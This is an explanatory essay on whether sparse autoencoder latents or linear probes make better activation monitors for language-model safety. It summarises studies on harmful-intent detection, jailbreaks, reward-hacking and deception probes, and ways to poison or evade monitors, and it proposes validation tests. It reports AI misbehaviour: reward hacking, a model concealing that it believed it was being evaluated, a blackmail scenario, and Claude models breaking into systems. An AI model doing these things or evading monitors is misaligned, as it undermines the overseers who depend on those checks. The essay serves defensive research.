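If dictionaries isolate the model's own concepts, detectors built on a few latents should generalize better to new inputs than probes that can use the whole activation. Smith and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2025, expecting SAEs to have an advantage. They built detectors for harmful intent from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

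The training set had 4,046 prompts, many of them altered to make the task harder. Four jailbreaks disguised harmful requests. Other edits made a dangerous-looking request harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two edits of the harmless kind that did not appear in training.

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 latents fitted it well and worked on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

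Some of the loss came from the reconstruction. Linear probes trained on x̂ instead of x scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. The information the SAE left out mattered mainly on new prompts, so an ordinary test set would have missed the problem.

The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set because every harmful example was an instruction. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on new prompts.

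### What the comparison tests

Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to the conclusion that SAEs had failed. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiment tests the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs.

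Smith and colleagues had listed similar possibilities. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the true signal, in which case choosing a few latents does not favour the signal. The question-mark latent is an example of this last problem.

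A member of the Google DeepMind team replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because it means they failed to find a concept people care about. That is a fair criticism of SAEs as a tool, since someone choosing a detector needs the one that works. But Marks is right about the theoretical implications. The experiment compared dense detectors with sparse ones without establishing whether Gemma uses the probe's direction or the selected latents, so it doesn't compare features the model uses with features it doesn't use.

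Other studies support this result. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on many different datasets and found that sparse probes on latents rarely outperformed linear probes, doing so when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. They did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes also outperformed SAE probes at detecting deception. Heindrich and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features generalise unevenly from one dataset to another.

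### Settings that favour latents

Some comparisons have instead favored latents. In a study after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues built classifiers for biology-related misuse and found a slight advantage for latents when they used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Suppose one latent fires on a pathogen's name early in a prompt, and another fires 500 tokens later on a request to make it spread more easily. Max-pooling gives the classifier both values at once, whereas a probe that reads a single token gets both pieces of information only if the model already represents both at that token.

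Smith and colleagues found little benefit from max-pooling on harmful intent. They suspect that Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message, so a single position is enough. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooled latents sometimes beat single-token probes but did not systematically beat attention probes, which can also use the whole prompt. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from reading many tokens, not from the dictionary. Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, have also reported results favouring SAEs for detecting personal data.

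### Deleting latents from a classifier

Marks considers it a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may rely on. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced a method of this kind, called SHIFT. The researchers trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. A person then looked through the latents that influenced the classifier and ablated those they judged to be about gender.

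Suppose the classifier adds 1 for evidence of nursing, subtracts 1 for evidence of teaching at a university, adds 1 for a woman and subtracts 1 for a man. Every training example scores 2 or −2. A male nurse scores 1 − 1 = 0, which favors neither profession. With gender deleted, he scores 1 and is correctly classified as a nurse.

The causal question in SHIFT is which latents change the classifier's output. It doesn't matter whether the language model uses them for anything else. But their labels still have to be correct, and the list has to include all the important ones. If gender is split among many latents, or a latent for a particular name has absorbed it, deleting the obvious gender latents leaves part of the cue in place.

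Marks values the method because it needs no labelled data that separates gender from profession. In a more serious version of this problem, a model might tell people either what it considers correct or what it expects them to consider correct, and data on which the two differ could be hard to collect. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

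The evidence for SHIFT has also weakened, because simply deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one, but still thinks the argument for trying it is sound.

### Neurons as detectors

A model's neurons are part of its computation, so they should make good detectors if causal use were enough. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors without training a classifier. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked them using the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, an automatically generated description of the neuron, and a readout of what it adds to the output.

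These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had labels and the neurons did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using features from the model's computation. It still suggests that labels for the right target help a detector more than a guarantee that the model uses the detector's features. The neurons are a useful starting point when there are no labels yet.

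### Reading the situation instead of the action

Stopping an action before the model takes it is a harder task for a monitor, and one where it is easy to mistake a correlation for a forecast. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) tested three kinds of internal signal and found that none gave a robust warning.

The first was a direction that identified which model was running but did not predict its behavior. It separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases in which researchers had started an unsafe response and the model continued it.

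In Llama 3.1 8B, probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour scored 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another showed no benefit in five of the six pairings.

Even a probe that scores 0.80 may not detect anything about the action itself. Suppose a model behaves unsafely on 80% of prompts in one subject area and 20% in another, with equally many prompts in each. A probe that detects only the subject would rank a random unsafe case above a random safe one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either subject, it would do no better than chance.

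The third signal came from directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, and steering with them had effects. But when Fomin and colleagues compared two scenarios that began identically, the model's states were indistinguishable until the text first differed. This is unavoidable because a language model's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so no monitor can detect the fact that will decide the action before it appears in the text. The steering effects also looked less specific when compared with those of unrelated directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

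The difference between a predictive and a faithful latent matters in practice for a safety monitor. A predictive latent can represent the situation, which is present in the activation and correlates with the action across many prompts. To warn of one particular action, though, a monitor needs a variable that the action depends on and that already has its final value. The emotion directions show that a causal effect alone isn't enough, since pushing the activation along one of them can change behaviour even if the direction's natural value does little to predict what comes next.

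Detecting an action under way is easier. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. It first found a direction by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. According to Goodfire, its probes work well outside their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning.

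To check that the direction wasn't a spurious correlation, the researchers looked at the internet text that activates it most. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during a speed test. Such passages have little in common with the coding examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so they are good evidence that the direction tracks that idea. The check covers when the direction responds, but not what later layers do with it. Knowing when it responds may be enough for a monitor that only has to notice cheating.

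### The monitors that companies run

The two systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in January 2026 both read activations directly, without SAE latents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a separate language model scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores to reach a decision.

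In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in 100 led to a flag. A false alarm from the probe adds only a little computation. A miss is more serious, because the second classifier never receives the exchange.

The probe was built to predict, regardless of whether the model uses the information it reads. In tests on an earlier Claude model, it worked best when it read every layer, including any layers where the information had no further use. Its training labels came from another classifier that applies Anthropic's written rules, so it learned the company's definition of harm, which may differ from any concept of harm Claude has. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the separate classifiers than the classifiers' mistakes did with each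 other's, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

The whole system adds 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous one did. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. This is strong evidence that a predictive signal can be useful under attack, at least when a second classifier backs it up.

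Kramár and colleagues used their results to put probes for cyberattacks into Gemini, and they recommend adding a language model. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

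Demand for such monitors is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of how they solve problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team puts more weight on present-day safety work and less on its old aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations. Google DeepMind's team had shifted similarly a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic interpretability.

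Lindsey also prioritises finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as the recent cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Whether the model uses a feature matters far more in this work than in monitoring, because a fix based on a signal that merely accompanied the behaviour might leave the cause untouched.

### Work left for dictionaries

Unlike probes, dictionaries need no labels, and most of their remaining uses follow from that. A modest example is the question-mark latent, which exposed a fault in the data that Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed using linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the ordinary text on which a linear probe scored highest, so SAEs are not the only way to find them.

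Some newer methods are alternatives to dictionaries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked the findings with independent methods. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

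In June 2026, Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. Marks regards SAEs as a form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague, approximate interpretability should be useful already.

A latent can be useful for discovery even if it has serious faults. If it fires on a few examples of a behaviour that nobody expected, researchers can collect more examples, label them and train a probe. The latent may miss many cases because of splitting or absorption, and the model may never use it, but those misses don't carry over to the probe as long as the researchers also look for examples of the behaviour on which the latent didn't fire.

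## What a feature should pass before a monitor relies on it

A latent that works well as an alarm may be useless as an explanation, so the tests it should pass depend on how people use it. There are four main uses:

- Alarm: when the latent fires, a person or a second classifier reviews the conversation.
- Explanation: an auditor says that the model behaved as it did partly because of the feature the latent represents.
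- Action: someone changes the model's behaviour by steering with the latent or ablating it.
- Reassurance: someone cites the latent's silence as evidence that a behaviour did not occur.

In 2023, *What's your Use Case?* argued that different claims about a model's internals need different evaluations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) specifies what three uses require. A yes-or-no classifier only needs a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering needs the right group of directions, and editing a single fact needs the individual variables.

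In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) set out separate standards of evidence for descriptions, predictions, mechanistic roles and control. The standards for predictions, mechanistic roles and control correspond roughly to alarms, explanations and actions. The survey has no separate standard for reassurance, although it warns that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent.

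The table gives a standard for each use. The pairing of uses with tests is an inference from the experiments described earlier. The last column shows whether each test comes from a published source.

| Test | Alarm | Explanation | Action | Reassurance | Origin of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on named subtypes | Yes | Yes | If firing triggers it | Yes | Inferred |
| Precision at realistic base rates | Yes | No | If firing triggers it | No | Inferred |
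| Plain probe or direction as baseline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Random-dictionary baseline | No | Yes | No | No | Adapted |
| Joint ablation with controls | No | Yes | Yes | No | Published |
| New distributions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Other seeds and SAE families | No | Yes | No | No | Published |
| Repeat after each model update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published |

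A feature used for explanation doesn't need to pass the precision test, because an auditor examines chosen cases rather than millions of conversations. Nor does a feature used for reassurance, since false alarms don't make a miss more likely.

### Recall on named subtypes

Testers first list the subtypes the latent has to detect, then collect examples of each, labeled independently of the latent. The latent passes if its recall is high enough on each subtype. This test detects absorption, which average recall can hide.

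The number of examples limits what a perfect score can show. If a latent misses each case independently with probability m, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)^n. For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when m is 0.99%. So a latent with no misses in 300 cases has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

| Cases | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
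| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If the 300 cases are split equally among ten subtypes, each subtype has only 30, and its miss rate could be as high as 9.5%. The calculation also requires the cases to be independent and drawn from the population of interest. Ten rewordings each of 30 prompts provide much less evidence than 300 separate prompts.

### Precision at realistic base rates

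Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Ten million conversations then contain 100 harmful ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor catches every harmful conversation, only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

The latent passes if reviewers can handle this many alarms. A second classifier that keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones would reduce the alarms to 90 real and 100 false. Without a second classifier, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

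A balanced test set hides this problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a deception probe with an AUROC above 0.998. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest responses, the probe missed 4% of deceptive responses in one dataset. But if one response in 100,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

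### A plain probe as baseline

Next, testers train a linear probe on the same labelled examples and compare it with the latent at the same false-alarm rate. The probe should have access to as many tokens as the latent does. If the probe catches more cases, it should be the alarm. This test identifies latents that look good only because nobody tried the simpler method.

For reassurance, if the probe finds real cases on which the latent is silent, the latent's silence is weak evidence.

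A feature used for steering should be compared with a direction computed directly from activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark on controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replies in. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the dictionary, but the plain direction is the better choice for someone who only wants to control the language.

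### A random dictionary as baseline

A large dictionary offers many chances to find a good match by luck. Suppose each of 65,536 latents fires on a random half of all texts. On 16 labelled texts, eight deceptive and eight honest, each latent has a one in 65,536 chance of firing on exactly the deceptive ones, so on average one latent would match the labels perfectly by chance.

Testing on new examples would expose a latent that won the search by luck. The random baseline tests whether a dictionary that could not fully learn the model's directions would supply an equally good latent. Testers run the same search on an SAE with some parts frozen at random values, then compare its best latent with the original winner on new examples. Korznikov and colleagues proposed such baselines for whole SAE designs, so using them for one latent is an adaptation.

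A feature used only to raise an alarm does not need to pass this test, since a latent from a random dictionary that reliably detects fraud is still a good fraud detector. The test is needed when the feature is used to explain the model, because an explanation makes a claim about the model.

### Joint ablation with controls

If a feature is meant to explain a behaviour, testers should ablate all the latents that share its concept at once, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The group passes if ablating it weakens the behaviour much more than ablating control groups of similar size and activity, and barely affects unrelated tasks. This test catches by-products that predict the behaviour without contributing to it. Barez and colleagues recommend such checks before treating SAE features as meaningful units.

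An action also needs a steering test at the strength that people will actually use, with side effects measured at that strength.

The same problem affects linear probes. In 2026, an independent researcher tested directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several open models. In Gemma 2, the difference between average activations on the two kinds of prompt detected refusal well, and steering along it changed how often the model refused. But removing this direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. Removing a trained probe's direction did lower the rate. For sycophancy in Llama 3, the trained probe's direction was the one that failed. High detection accuracy was therefore no evidence that removing a direction would suppress the behaviour. The researcher saw the same mismatch after fine-tuning.

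The researcher wants every deployed probe to pass this removal test. That is reasonable for a probe that people use to control a model, but too strict for an alarm. An alarm can still be useful on jailbroken prompts, where the model represents the harm but the representation doesn't change its output. A probe can also fail the test because later layers compensate for the removal.

### New distributions

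Testers choose a latent and a threshold, then, without changing either, measure recall and false alarms on data sources they didn't use to make those choices. For a chat monitor, these might include long documents, other languages and new jailbreaks. The latent passes if both figures stay within limits set in advance. Testing on new sources catches latents that follow a cue specific to the original data, like the question marks in Google DeepMind's study. If the latent is used to support an explanation or an action, its ablation or steering effect must also persist on the new sources.

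*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compared SAE features for whether a question was answerable with probes on the residual stream. The probes did better on familiar data, but on new datasets the features ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

New data can also decide between two explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may use gender directly or use profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations are reproducible on the original data, but they predict different behaviour on new data. Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, check it on models they haven't studied, intervene with controls, and then test whether the claim generalises.

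### Other seeds and SAE families

Testers repeat the search with a different training seed and a different SAE design. An explanation passes if the new dictionaries contain a group of latents that fires on the same cases and has a similar effect when ablated. Individual latents don't have to match. This test catches explanations that describe one dictionary rather than the model. Barez and colleagues also recommend trying several SAE variants and treating the features as one valid approximate decomposition among others.

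The dictionary's training text should vary too. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that the best refusal latent in one SAE was too broad and steered worse than a plain refusal direction. An SAE trained on chat data produced more interpretable refusal latents that steered effectively. An auditor with only the first SAE might have wrongly concluded that the model had no clear feature for refusal.

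Alarms and actions can skip this test, because they use one fixed dictionary whose performance testers can measure directly.

### A repeat after each update

An update to the model can make a monitor's threshold unreliable while barely changing AUROC, the usual accuracy score. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with an updated version. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, covering 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any combination.

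AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. A downward shift is more dangerous because the probe misses more harmful prompts. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell from 74% to 37%.

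Testers can correct the false-alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts on the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the nine combinations of the first phase, this brought the rate back to its target. But the stored set needs protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of its prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, because the planted prompts were counted as harmless when the threshold was reset.

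Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update. In three of five training runs, the attacker hid one of three targeted categories of harm from the probe, and neither AUROC nor a check on harmless prompts revealed it. A check using a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal it, but they designed that check after seeing the attack.

These were linear probes, but a latent with a fixed threshold has the same weakness. After an update, a latent passes only if its recall on every subtype and its false-alarm rate are still within their limits. If it is used for explanations or actions, the causal tests also need to be repeated, because Anthropic reported that the causal effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during post-training.

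If developers have trained a model against a monitor, they need to test separately whether the behaviour is still detectable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does.

### Two published frameworks

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for judging claims that a model component performs a particular computation. Its five tiers, defined in *Verdicts*, are proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. To leave the first tier, a claim needs an ablation effect larger than that of a random control of the same size. The third tier also requires sufficiency and specificity, and the fourth requires agreement between methods with different assumptions. The weakest type of evidence sets the tier, so a strong steering result can't compensate for an unreliable measurement. The framework's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires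 a verdict to list what remains untested.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places most SAE features in the first tier and says the strongest come close to the second. The main open questions are whether the same features appear with other methods and training runs, and whether another label would fit them equally well. For example, a "deception" feature might respond to formal language with negation. Testers should check that it does not activate on sarcasm, fiction or hypothetical cases.

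The low verdict is fair for a typical latent, but some of the criticism is too broad. The case study describes agreement between seeds as not systematically measured, but Paulo and Belrose measured it across whole dictionaries. More importantly, the tiers grade claims about mechanisms rather than detection, so a latent that detects the behaviour very well could stay in the first tier forever, and one in the third could still miss an entire subtype.

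Joshi and colleagues instead ask whether each claim matches its evidence. They distinguish three levels:

- Association: the activations predict refusal.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, a different activation would have produced a refusal.

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. A low reconstruction error or an accurate description of when a latent fires is only evidence of association. Under the checklist, researchers state what they measured, the level of evidence their method provides, the level their claim requires, which alternative explanations remain, what they varied and where the result applies.

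In a pilot study, language models rated 186 claims from 50 papers. About half had wording that could imply more than the method established. The share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Joshi and colleagues would probably object to exempting alarms from causal tests. They argue that safety-critical uses require knowing why a method works and when it will stop working. But they also say that an intervention that changes refusal on tested prompts doesn't show that the result extends to new jailbreaks. Testing on new distributions addresses that risk more directly than causal tests do, although it covers only the shifts that testers think to try. They also cite Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini probes as an example of claims that match the evidence, since it reports how well the monitors perform without claiming to explain the model.

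### A hypothetical "deception" latent

Suppose a latent fires on stories in which characters lie, and someone proposes using it to monitor a coding assistant for deception. The results in this table are invented, but each failure resembles a real one.

| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on subtypes | Catches 294 of 300 outright lies, 270 of 300 cases of false flattery and 36 of 300 false claims to have run tests | Fails on the last |
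| Precision | Fires on 2% of honest conversations, mostly fiction and sarcasm | Fails |
| Plain probe | At the same false-alarm rate, catches 840 of the 900 cases, against 600 for the latent | Latent loses |
| Random dictionary | Its best latent catches 350 of the 900 | Latent wins |
| Joint ablation | The rate of lying in stories falls from 30% to 29% without the latent, to 15% without a group of six, and to 29% without control groups | Only the group passes |
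| New distributions | Recall falls from 67% to 25% on transcripts of real coding work | Fails |
| Other seeds | The group recurs in three of three dictionaries, the latent in one | Only the group passes |
| Model update | False alarms rise from 2% to 9% | Needs a new threshold and a full retest |

The latent is a worse alarm than the probe. If one conversation in 100,000 is deceptive and the three subtypes are equally common, about one in 3,000 of the latent's alarms is real. The latent may still help find examples for training the probe.

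An auditor could say that the group of six contributes to lying in stories, provided its effect on unrelated tasks is small. The evidence doesn't support calling the single latent the model's "deception feature", or using the group to explain a false claim about tests. Anyone who wants to reduce lying by suppressing the group would first have to show that this works on coding tasks and does better than suppressing a plain direction.

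The worst use of this latent is to treat its failure to fire as evidence that a transcript is honest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains a false claim to have run tests, and the latent does not fire. Because it misses 88% of such claims and does not fire on 98% of honest transcripts, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Using the overall recall of 67% instead would give 3.6%, which is far too low.
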